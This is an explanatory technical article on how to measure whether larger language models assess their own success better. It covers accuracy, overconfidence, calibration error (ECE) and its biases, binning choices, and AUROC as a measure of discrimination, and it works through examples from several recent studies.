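# Accuracy, calibration and discrimination in measuring whether larger AI models assess themselves better

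## Accuracy, calibration and discrimination in a model's self-assessment

A large language model's self-assessment is its stated or measured probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. When this probability is low, a system can look up a source, spend more computing time, hand the task to a stronger model or decline it. Since about 2022, researchers have asked whether larger and newer models assess themselves better, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, attribute some of the disagreement about how well models can judge their own limits to the many ways researchers obtain a model's confidence. Scoring matters too, because the usual scores depend on how often a model succeeds as well as on how well it assesses itself.

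The raw data for each task are a pair of numbers, a confidence *p* between 0 and 1 and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it failed. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) collected such pairs on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. The prompt gave the task and then read: "Before starting, estimate the probability that you will complete this task successfully." Each model later attempted each task up to 32 times.

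On one of these tasks, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, estimated its chance of success at 88% and failed all 32 attempts. The far larger GLM-5.2 gave the same estimate and succeeded 26 times (81%), so its estimate was much more accurate. It is hard to tell from this task alone whether GLM-5.2 is better at judging itself or only better at programming. On another task, the small model's estimate was much more accurate than on the first. It gave 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts (3%), while GLM-5.2 gave 96% and succeeded 29 times (91%).

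### Four quantities

Accuracy, *a*, is the share of tasks the model solves: *a* = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*. It is also the base rate of success, which the confidences have to predict. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured overconfidence in models from three developers on 1,140 Python coding tasks and found that every model was overconfident.

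A model is calibrated if, for every probability *q* it states, it solves a share *q* of the tasks to which it gives that probability. In symbols, Pr(*y* = 1 | *p* = *q*) = *q*. If a model gives ten tasks 70%, it should solve seven of them. Every calibrated model has zero overconfidence, but an uncalibrated model can have it too. Suppose a model states 90% on half its tasks and 10% on the other half, and solves half of each. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 50%, but its stated probability is 40 points too high on the first half and 40 points too low on the second.

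Discrimination is the degree to which a model's confidence is higher on tasks it solves than on tasks it fails. To assess it, one compares the distribution of confidence *p* among successes, Pr(*p* | *y* = 1), with its distribution among failures, Pr(*p* | *y* = 0). If the two distributions are the same, confidence doesn't help predict which tasks the model will fail.

A model can do perfectly on either calibration or discrimination and badly on the other. A model that assigns 90% confidence to each of ten tasks and solves nine is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Its user learns that about one task in ten will fail, but not which one. A second model might solve five tasks out of ten, assigning 99% confidence to those five and 90% to the five it fails. Its discrimination is perfect, because a threshold of 95% would separate every success from every failure. But its mean confidence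 is 94.5% and its accuracy is 50%, and a user who relied on the 90% figure would expect most of those five tasks to succeed when all of them fail.

(In this second case the excess sits entirely on the failures, since no probability is too high for a task that succeeds. Where success is partly luck, every number can be too high while the order stays right. A model with true chances of 70%, 40% and 10% on three tasks might state 95%, 85% and 75%.)

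A model can have a low calibration error and still barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models that run on a laptop. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, answered 89.2% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, was only 0.068. But its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, warn that a model that always gives its average accuracy as its confidence looks well calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right. Pavlovic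 (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, makes the same point with an image classifier that always predicts "cat" at 70% confidence and has zero calibration error on a set where 70% of the pictures are cats.

A single model can also be better calibrated on one subject but discriminate better on another. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its confidence before it answered. On trivia questions, its ECE was 0.071 and its AUROC was 0.656. On logic puzzles, its calibration was far worse, with an ECE of 0.341, but its discrimination was better, with an AUROC of 0.767.

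Calibration can improve without the model learning anything about itself, because anyone with a batch of graded answers can fit a rule that turns each stated number into a more accurate one. Shen did this with 200 questions per dataset. For the smallest Gemma model, on the science questions, the rule cut ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. The rule was strictly increasing (a higher stated number always became a higher corrected number), so the order of the tasks did not change and AUROC stayed at 0.516.

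The literature often uses different words for these properties, or the same word for different ones. Psychologists who study human confidence call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", and they call a general tendency to high or low confidence "metacognitive bias". Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, wrote that researchers often conflate the two when they interpret data. Research on AI models has a similar problem. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, report that "calibration" holds steady across model sizes, but they use AUROC, which does not measure calibration in the sense used here. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports better calibration in larger models based on a lower Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, which also depends on things other than calibration.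 Two papers that disagree about whether calibration improves with scale may therefore have measured different properties.

### When the confidence comes, and from where

A model's confidence can be measured before it attempts a task (in-advance confidence) or after it has produced an answer (after-the-fact confidence). Kale's prompt for the first kind gives the model only the question, and the model has to estimate its chance of solving it without starting on a solution. The prompt for the second kind includes the question and the model's own answer, and the model has to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

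Finlay and colleagues distinguish a model's chance of success given the prompt alone from its chance given the prompt, its reasoning and its final answer. A model's attempts at one task usually vary, so if it solves a task six times in ten, a perfect forecaster would give it a 60% chance before it answers. Once an answer exists, it is either right or wrong, and a perfect judge would give a probability of 0 or 1. Better discrimination is therefore possible after answering, but models don't always achieve it. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.500 before answering to 0.791 afterwards on mathematics problems, but fell from 0.767 to 0.695 on logic puzzles.

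On long tasks, a model can also assess itself partway through. Barkan and colleagues asked models for a new estimate after each action they took while fixing faults in real software. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target of such an estimate as the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. The target could instead be the chance that the current step is correct, but a long task has many valid routes, so "correct" has no clear meaning for a single step.

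Models that reason at length before they reply make it even harder to separate predictions made in advance from judgments made after solving the problem, because they can work out the entire solution in hidden text before giving their estimate. Barkan and colleagues prevented this on their short coding tasks by setting the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero, but few people would use the models that way for hard problems.

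Researchers also differ in where they get the number. The simplest source is a probability that the model states in text. A second source is the probability that the model assigns internally to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability the model assigned to "true", which they called P(True). A third source is a trained prediction head, a small extra component that learns from a record of past successes and failures to predict new ones. Kadavath and colleagues used one to obtain P(IK), for "I know", from the question alone. P(True) is therefore an after-the-fact measure and P(IK) an in-advance one, so comparing them changes both the timing of the assessment and the source of the number.

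The source of a confidence estimate can matter as much as the choice of model. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained simple predictors on the internal activations of five open models and compared them with the models' stated confidence. On factual questions, before any answer was given, the predictors' ECE was 0.18 lower and their AUROC 0.11 higher. On mathematics, the gains were only 0.01 and 0.05. How far such a predictor measures the model's *self*-assessment is debatable, because it was trained on graded outcomes that the model may never have drawn on in stating its confidence. Token probabilities need no such training, and Steyvers and Peters report that they usually discriminate better than stated confidence, but they are not necessarily better calibrated. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of models that grade written answers,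 stated confidence had the lowest ECE in all six conditions.

### What "scale" stands for

The most literal measure of scale is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Kadavath and colleagues compared models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and Shen compared models of 0.5 to 14 billion. Developers of commercial models often don't disclose the number, so *BAS* (2026) plots confidence against size for only some of its twelve models and uses accuracy in place of size for the full set. Other papers compare the larger and smaller models that one developer sells in the same generation, as *ConfidenceBench* does with Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, or treat a newer release as a step up in scale.

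Barkan and colleagues ordered their models by a capability score, the average of their scores on four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). One of the four is the set of coding tasks on which they also measured confidence, so a model's capability score depends partly on its accuracy on the tasks it is forecasting.

Accuracy tends to rise along all of these measures, and other things change with it. *Blind Spots* reports different results for two models with the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. One is Qwen3.5-9B, and the other is Tmax-9B, a version of it with further training for terminal work. On the easier of two benchmarks, Tmax-9B solved 55% of the tasks and was overconfident by 22 percentage points, while Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% and was overconfident by 38 points.

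### The inference under test

The best-known source of the claim that self-assessment improves with scale is the 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. Steyvers and Peters repeat the claim in their review, for both calibration and discrimination, and *BAS* concludes that larger and more accurate models tend to give more reliable confidence estimates. In outline, the reasoning is that the score improved with scale, so self-knowledge improved.

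In a recent study, Suvarna and colleagues correctly describe the small models as less well calibrated. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the easier benchmark and was overconfident by 13 points, compared with 38 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Adding overconfidence to accuracy gives each model's mean stated confidence, which was about 80% for Qwen3.5-9B, 77% for Tmax-9B and 86% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's accuracy was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its stated confidence was only about 6 points higher. Its calibration was better mainly because its accuracy was closer to a level of stated confidence that was already high in the smaller models.

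On the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their forecasts by nearly as much as their success rates fell. So the forecasts reflect some knowledge of their own abilities, but it is hard to tell whether the larger model has more of it. Inferring this from a better score assumes that the score would have improved even if accuracy had stayed the same, and people who make the inference seldom defend that assumption. Fleming and Lau describe this problem in humans, where the same person appears to discriminate better on an easy task than on a hard one.

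In a hypothetical example, two models attempt the same 300 tasks, of which 100 are easy, 100 medium and 100 hard. For every task, each model's stated chance of success equals its actual success rate in that difficulty group.

| Task group | Small model solves | Small model states | Large model solves | Large model states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (100) | 90 | 90% | 98 | 98% |
| Medium (100) | 50 | 50% | 90 | 90% |
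| Hard (100) | 10 | 10% | 70 | 70% |
| All (300) | 150 | 50% on average | 258 | 86% on average |

The small model's accuracy is 50% and the large model's is 86%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so each model's confidence matches its success rate in every group of tasks, but it doesn't indicate which tasks within a group the model will fail. The large model has fewer failures to predict, 42 against 150. The small model's confidence ranges from 10% to 90%, and the large model's only from 70% to 98%. The standard scores give different answers about whether the large model assesses itself better.

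## How rising accuracy lowers expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, so it falls when either one moves toward the other. A larger model can have a lower ECE than a smaller one because it states less confidence on the tasks it fails, or because it solves more tasks while stating the same confidence. The second change requires no improvement in self-assessment, and it accounts for most of the fall in ECE across the small language models that Shen tested.

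### The formula and a small case

To compute ECE, researchers sort *n* predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin *b*, they take the gap between its accuracy, acc(*b*), and its mean confidence, conf(*b*), and ignore the sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, *n*(*b*):

ECE = Σ (*n*(*b*) / *n*) × |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|

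Pavlovic works through an example with nine pictures, which a classifier labels as cat, dog or toad. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. With five bins of equal width, the lowest two are empty and the other three look like this:

| Bin | Confidences | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60% | 0.51, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
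| 60–80% | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 3 of 4 | 0.6875 | 0.750 | 0.0625 |
| 80–100% | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 2 of 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.200) / 9 = 0.104. The classifier is overconfident in the lowest and highest of these bins and underconfident in the middle one, but ECE adds up the gaps regardless of direction.

### Why ECE can't be smaller than the average overconfidence

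Suppose one keeps the signs and averages conf(*b*) − acc(*b*) over the bins with the same weights. The result is mean confidence minus accuracy, which is the model's overconfidence. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. It follows that

ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|.

In the example, mean confidence is 0.716 and accuracy is 0.667, so ECE must be at least the difference, 0.049. It is higher because the middle bin's underconfidence cancels some of the other two bins' overconfidence in that difference, but not in ECE. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so it contains no information beyond those two averages.

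Shen uses this bound to show that temperature scaling, a popular correction, must sometimes fail. The method divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same constant. A large constant moves the confidences toward 50%, but none of them can cross it. If a model always states more than 50% confidence and solves fewer than half its tasks, its mean confidence stays above 50% whatever the constant, so its ECE stays above 0.5 minus its accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, answered 22.4% of the questions correctly on TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Its ECE after temperature scaling could not go below 0.276, and the best constant left it at 0.283. In eight of the study's 22 model-test pairs, the corrected ECE was 0.2 to 3 percentage points above this limit.

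### A model that always states 90%

If several versions of a model, each larger than the last, all assign 90% confidence to every answer, then every prediction falls in the same bin and ECE is the absolute difference between 0.9 and accuracy. ECE is 0.40 for a version with 50% accuracy, 0.20 for one with 70%, and zero for one with 90%.

Every version states 90% confidence on every task, so its confidence can't be used to predict which tasks it will fail. Yet a chart of these results would show calibration improving steadily with size until it was perfect, because ECE falls by 0.01 for each percentage point of accuracy gained, up to 90%. Further gains raise ECE again. At 99% accuracy the model is underconfident and its ECE is 0.09, the same as at 81%.

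The improvement up to 90% still helps users, because taking the stated number at face value would badly mislead them with the first version but not with the one that solves 90% of the tasks. ECE is therefore a reasonable way to measure whether people can trust the stated numbers on this set of tasks, but not whether the model has become better at judging itself.

### Eleven small language models

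Real models come close to this imaginary case. Shen's eleven models gave a whole-number confidence with each answer on two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both tests, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%.

The table gives the results on ARC-Challenge for two of the three model families. The accuracy plus ECE column is not in the paper. By the bound above, a model's mean confidence can't exceed this sum, and equals it if the model is overconfident in every bin.

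| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.834 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.875 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.979 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.922 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.941 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.942 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.726 | 0.224 | 0.950 | 0.544 |
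| Gemma 3 12B | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.960 | 0.509 |

From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, accuracy rises by 64 percentage points and ECE falls by 62. AUROC is near chance (0.5) for both models. Calibration improves, Shen writes, because "accuracy climbs toward a fixed confidence level, not because larger models hedge".

The Qwen models are a partial exception, since their AUROC rises from 0.522 to 0.655. But ECE and AUROC did not improve together at the first two steps up in model size. The largest drop in ECE, from 0.497 to 0.210, came between the two smallest models, where AUROC fell slightly. At the next step, AUROC improved but ECE got slightly worse, even though accuracy rose by 8.5 points. ECE most likely worsened because stated confidence rose faster than accuracy.

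Gemma's flat AUROC is also specific to the science questions. On TruthfulQA, it rises from 0.489 in the smallest model to 0.640 in the largest. The largest model discriminates better on TruthfulQA than on the science questions but is worse calibrated there, with an accuracy of only 67% and an ECE of 0.262. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the same pattern on logic puzzles.

The high confidence doesn't seem to come from the wording of one prompt. When Shen reworded the prompt for three of the models and repeated TruthfulQA, median confidence was 0.90 to 0.95, while accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. However, the study covers only multiple-choice questions and compressed versions of fairly small models.

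*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports results for larger and newer models, averaged over three tests of knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Qwen3-30B had an accuracy of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.17, while the much larger Qwen3-235B had an accuracy of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.13. ECE fell by only 0.04 while accuracy rose by 0.11. The sum of accuracy and ECE rose from 0.85 to 0.92, which suggests that the larger model also stated higher confidence, and that this offset some of the benefit of its extra accuracy.

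On very hard tests, by contrast, a habit of high confidence produces a very large ECE. The main models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) had accuracies of 16% to 29% on *MMLU-Pro*, which has ten options per question. Their mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, so their ECE was at least about 0.60. Such a model could cut its ECE by more than half by answering more questions correctly, even if its stated confidence stayed the same.

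### Training can move the fixed number instead

ECE also falls when the confidence a model usually states moves closer to its accuracy, and this too can happen without any gain in discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for inaccurate confidence. The reward was *z* − (*c* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A model maximises this reward by solving problems and giving high confidence only to correct solutions. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise.

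This kind of training has the model generate answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An answer with 20% confidence can rarely be rewarded if the model almost never produces one. Before training, fewer than 5% of Qwen3-8B's answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the share was only slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward or away from any confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model already states it. So the model shifted between a few high values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but it didn't learn to give its wrong answers low confidence.

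The trained model's confidence also responded weakly to difficulty. From Math500 to MinervaMath, a harder set of mathematics problems, its success rate dropped by 39.1% but its mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%. A low ECE on problems like those in Math500 would therefore be a poor guide to its ECE on MinervaMath. When Wang and colleagues first trained the model on examples with evenly spread confidence values, both calibration and discrimination improved under all five reward schemes they tried.

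### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

Rising accuracy lowers ECE only if confidence stays the same or rises more slowly than accuracy. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) found the opposite pattern in image classifiers small enough for cheap sensors and other tiny devices. They trained 90 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and took confidence from the models' internal probabilities. In one family, the smallest model had 22,000 parameters, 41.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.013. A model with 1.2 million parameters had 71.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.110. The largest, with 4.7 million parameters, had 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.082.

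Mean confidence explains most of this. It was 0.425 in the smallest model, almost equal to that model's accuracy, and about 0.83 in the model with 1.2 million parameters. From the smaller model to the larger, confidence rose by 40 percentage points and accuracy by 30. Alnemari and colleagues call the smallest model's low ECE mainly a "global-match artifact", because its average confidence happened to match its accuracy.

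The smallest model did better than that description suggests. Its ECE of 0.013 over 15 bins means that the typical gap between confidence and accuracy within a bin was small, so it was well calibrated by the usual definition. A match between the two overall averages makes a low ECE possible but doesn't guarantee it, because large errors in different bins can cancel out. The model also had some ability to discriminate, since its mean confidence was 0.57 on pictures it classified correctly and 0.32 on the others. The result doesn't support the idea that small models are better at judging themselves in general.

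The two largest models in a second family from the study, with 9.0 and 19.8 million parameters, give a cleaner comparison. Their accuracies were almost identical, at 70.0% and 70.2%, but ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.072, so accuracy can't be responsible for the change.

Research on image classifiers had already produced conflicting conclusions about how size affects calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) concluded that calibration was getting worse even as classifiers became more accurate, and named model capacity as one cause. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older models.

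Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary pictures. For example, one large vision transformer misclassified 11.8% of pictures and had an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one misclassified 19.4% and had an ECE of 0.010. On blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures, the larger models in most families were better calibrated. The effect of size on calibration therefore depended on the generation of models and the difficulty of the pictures.

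The bound on ECE helps explain why difficulty matters so much. Most of the classifiers became more overconfident as the pictures got worse, because their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. A model that kept more of its accuracy therefore had a smaller gap between the two. One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on clean pictures, so its ECE improved when corruption brought its accuracy down toward its confidence. Minderer and colleagues warn against reading this as good calibration. The example model that always states 90% would also improve its ECE if its accuracy fell from 99% toward 90%, even though its stated confidence never changed.

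### Errors in the estimate

Researchers estimate ECE from a limited number of tasks, and some of the errors in that estimate also shrink as accuracy rises.

Wide bins can make ECE too low, because predictions that are too high cancel out others in the same bin that are too low.

Narrow bins can overstate calibration error because they contain few predictions. For Pavlovic's nine pictures, ECE is 0.049 with one bin, 0.104 with five, 0.176 with ten, and 0.409 if each picture has its own bin. Splitting a bin can never lower ECE, again because of the triangle inequality. Some of the increase may reflect real errors that the wider bins hid, but some of it is spurious. A single prediction at 70% is either right or wrong, so a bin containing only that prediction has a gap of 30 or 70 points, even if 70% was the right probability.

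The size of this sampling error depends on accuracy. Suppose a bin holds 20 tasks, each with a true 50% chance of success, and the model's stated confidence is 50% for all of them. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it will solve exactly ten tasks only about 18% of the time. On average, its observed accuracy will differ from 50% by 8.8 percentage points, a gap of 0.088. If the true chance and the stated confidence are both 95%, the number of successes varies less and the expected gap is only 0.036. A model that moved from the first case to the second would lower its measured ECE by about 0.05 on average, even though it was perfectly calibrated in both. With 200 tasks in the bin, the expected gaps would be about 0.028 and 0.012.

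The same thing would happen to the two perfectly calibrated models in the hypothetical example with 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard tasks. On a fresh sample of 300 tasks, grouped by stated confidence, the expected ECE would be about 0.029 for the small model and 0.024 for the large one, although the true value is zero for both.

Minderer and colleagues derive a formula for this bias. It applies to the squared gap, which is easier to analyse than the absolute one. Let *A* be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let *C* be the confidence. In a bin with *n*(*b*) predictions, the squared gap is too large on average by

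(1 / *n*(*b*)) × (Var[*A*] + Var[*C*] − 2 Cov[*A*, *C*]).

The observed squared gap is biased upward because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The variance of the observed gap is the variance of *C* − *A* for one prediction, divided by the number of predictions. When confidence is constant, the variance for one prediction is Var[*A*] = *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy in the bin. This is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. For the bin of 20 tasks with constant confidence, the bias in the squared gap is therefore 0.0125 at 50% accuracy and 0.0024 at 95%.

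The covariance term reduces the bias when the model is more confident on the tasks it gets right, because the term is then positive and is subtracted. A model that discriminates well within a bin therefore gets a slightly better ECE estimate, even though ECE isn't supposed to measure discrimination.

These biases can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues compared image classifiers that differed in size and training, after using temperature scaling to remove differences in average confidence. ECE had a nearly linear relationship with the rate of classification errors, but the number of bins determined whether the same predictions made more accurate models look better or worse calibrated. Using more bins left fewer pictures in each, which increased the bias, especially for less accurate models. The conclusion depended on the number of bins even with 40,000 test pictures,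 far more than the 1,271 science questions in Shen's test.

### Confidence in round numbers

Language models' stated confidence is also hard to bin because it clusters on a few values. When Dai and Wang asked six models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, each used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) report in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used only eight values when it classified the sentiment of film reviews, and stated 95% in more than half of cases.

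A single stated confidence level can account for nearly all of a model's ECE. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on 68.4% of questions and was right on about 79% of those. These answers contributed roughly 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 of its total ECE of 0.15. If the model kept stating 100% as often but got more of those questions right, its ECE would fall by almost as much as its overall error rate.

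Clustering also makes the estimate sensitive to arbitrary choices about bins. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers. LLaMA-4-Maverick had 0.115 and 0.078. If 40% of answers have the same confidence, ten bins can't each hold a tenth of the answers unless the researcher splits identical values between bins. With ten equal-width bins, round numbers such as 70%, 80% and 90% fall exactly on the edges. In Pavlovic's example with ten such bins, moving the prediction at 0.70 from the bin below that edge to the bin above it raises ECE from 0.176 to 0.236.

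When a model uses only a couple of dozen different confidence values, giving each value its own bin avoids the problem of bin width. The gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin then corresponds directly to the definition of calibration. Sampling error remains, and it is worst for the values the model rarely uses.

ECE also depends on how a model is asked for its confidence. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 0 to 20 instead of their original scale, accuracy stayed about the same, but ECE fell by 0.02 to 0.04 for all six models. On the original scale, the larger and smaller LLaMA-4 models differed in ECE by only 0.02. A reader comparing studies that used different scales could therefore easily mistake the effect of the scale for an effect of model size.

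Clustering does not always explain high ECE, though. Merdjanovska and colleagues turned Qwen3-32B's few stated confidence values into hundreds of different ones by weighting each possible digit by the probability the model assigned to it. The model remained overconfident, and its average ECE across four datasets only fell from 0.235 to 0.234.

### Corrected estimators

Several methods try to remove the estimation errors. One keeps the bins and subtracts the bias. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a version for the absolute gap, in which the researcher simulates many new sets of outcomes, using each bin's observed accuracy as its true accuracy. The average ECE of the simulated sets is normally higher than the original ECE, because simulation adds another round of sampling error. The researcher subtracts this difference, which estimates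 the bias, from the original ECE. The result can be slightly negative. For squared ECE, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the uncorrected bias becomes negligible only when the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

Other methods do without bins. Some fit a smooth curve, estimating accuracy at each confidence level from nearby predictions. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses part of the data to fit a rule that predicts accuracy from stated confidence. For each remaining prediction, the rule has to indicate only whether the confidence is too high or too low. The prediction contributes *p* − *y*, the confidence minus the outcome, if the rule indicates too high, and *y* − *p* if too low. The estimate is the average of these contributions.

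For the model that always states 90% and solves half its tasks, the rule soon learns that 90% is too high. Each failure then contributes 0.9 and each success −0.1, which gives the correct average of 0.40. For a perfectly calibrated model, there is no pattern to learn, so the rule's predictions are no better than chance. Because the rule makes these predictions on unseen data, the contributions average out to zero instead of adding up to a spurious error. For a miscalibrated model, wrong predictions make the estimate too low, so the method underestimates ECE on average, whereas ordinary binning tends to overestimate it.

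To compare estimators on cases where the true calibration error was known, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 real binary classifiers, fitted a separate model to the relationship between confidence and outcomes, and drew new outcomes from that model. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the error on 69% to 98% of the draws, while the versions of V-ECE did so on 13% to 34%. The standard version of V-ECE was more accurate than the smoothing methods, but about as accurate as ordinary binning with equal numbers of predictions per bin. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting.

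For studies of scale, ranking models correctly matters more than getting each value right. In the two-way case, the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same data ranked the classifiers better than V-ECE did. But most of these classifiers were very well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, so the results may not carry over to language models with errors ten or twenty times as large.

None of these methods removes the drop in ECE for the model that always states 90%. Its true ECE falls from 0.40 to zero as its accuracy rises, so even a perfect estimator would show the drop.

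The estimation errors matter less when the difference in ECE is large. In Shen's results, they are trivial next to the drop in Gemma's ECE from 0.687 to 0.068. They matter more when ECE is already low, as with the two largest Qwen models, which scored 0.043 and 0.023 on the same 1,271 questions. A perfectly calibrated model with 90% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.007 on that test if all its answers fell in one bin, and about 0.012 if they were spread evenly over three bins.

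## What AUROC measures and how it shifts with task difficulty

AUROC uses the order of a model's confidences, not their values, so it avoids the main problem with ECE. A model that always states 90% has an AUROC of 0.5 whether it solves half its tasks or nearly all of them. But AUROC also depends on which tasks the model solves, and those change as models improve.

### Comparing successes with failures

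The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of successes with confidence above it against the share of failures above it. The area under it equals the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure, as Opitz (2024) explains in *Schroedinger's Threshold*. Ties count as half. With *n*₁ successes and *n*₀ failures,

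AUROC = (pairs where the success has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (*n*₁ × *n*₀).

Suppose a model solves three tasks, to which it gave 95%, 80% and 70%, and fails two, to which it gave 80% and 60%. There are six pairs:

| | Failure at 80% | Failure at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Success at 80% | ½ | 1 |
| Success at 70% | 0 | 1 |

The total is 4.5, so AUROC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A value of 1 means every success had higher confidence than every failure, and a value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident when it failed.

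### Rescaling confidence doesn't change the order

Rescaling every confidence with a strictly increasing function, such as squaring, preserves which of two confidences is higher and whether they are equal. Every cell of the table above therefore stays the same, and so does AUROC. Shen proves the more general result that any set of tasks a threshold selects after rescaling is also a set that some threshold selected before it.

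Temperature scaling is one such function, and so is Platt scaling if its slope is positive. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of the confidence by a fitted slope and adds a fitted constant. The constant lets it move confidences across 50%. Both methods can therefore repair calibration without improving discrimination, as Platt scaling did for Shen's smallest Gemma model. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), which tested models on questions in 16 African languages, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 and left the ranking of answers unchanged.

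Isotonic regression, a third common correction, fits a step function, which is not strictly increasing and so can give different confidence levels the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one, which makes AUROC exactly 0.5.

Shen's result always holds for a single stated confidence, but it may not hold when the confidence is the highest of several probabilities. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, applied temperature scaling to 523 image classifiers, and AUROC usually improved. These classifiers spread their probability over 1,000 categories, and temperature scaling adjusts all of them before the highest is selected. Suppose a classifier gives three categories 50%, 49% and 1% for one picture, and 48%, 26% and 26%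 for another. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top probabilities become 51% and 63%, so the second picture now ranks above the first.

### In what sense AUROC ignores the base rate

AUROC compares the distributions of confidence among successes and among failures. If both distributions stay the same, changing the number of successes or failures doesn't change AUROC.

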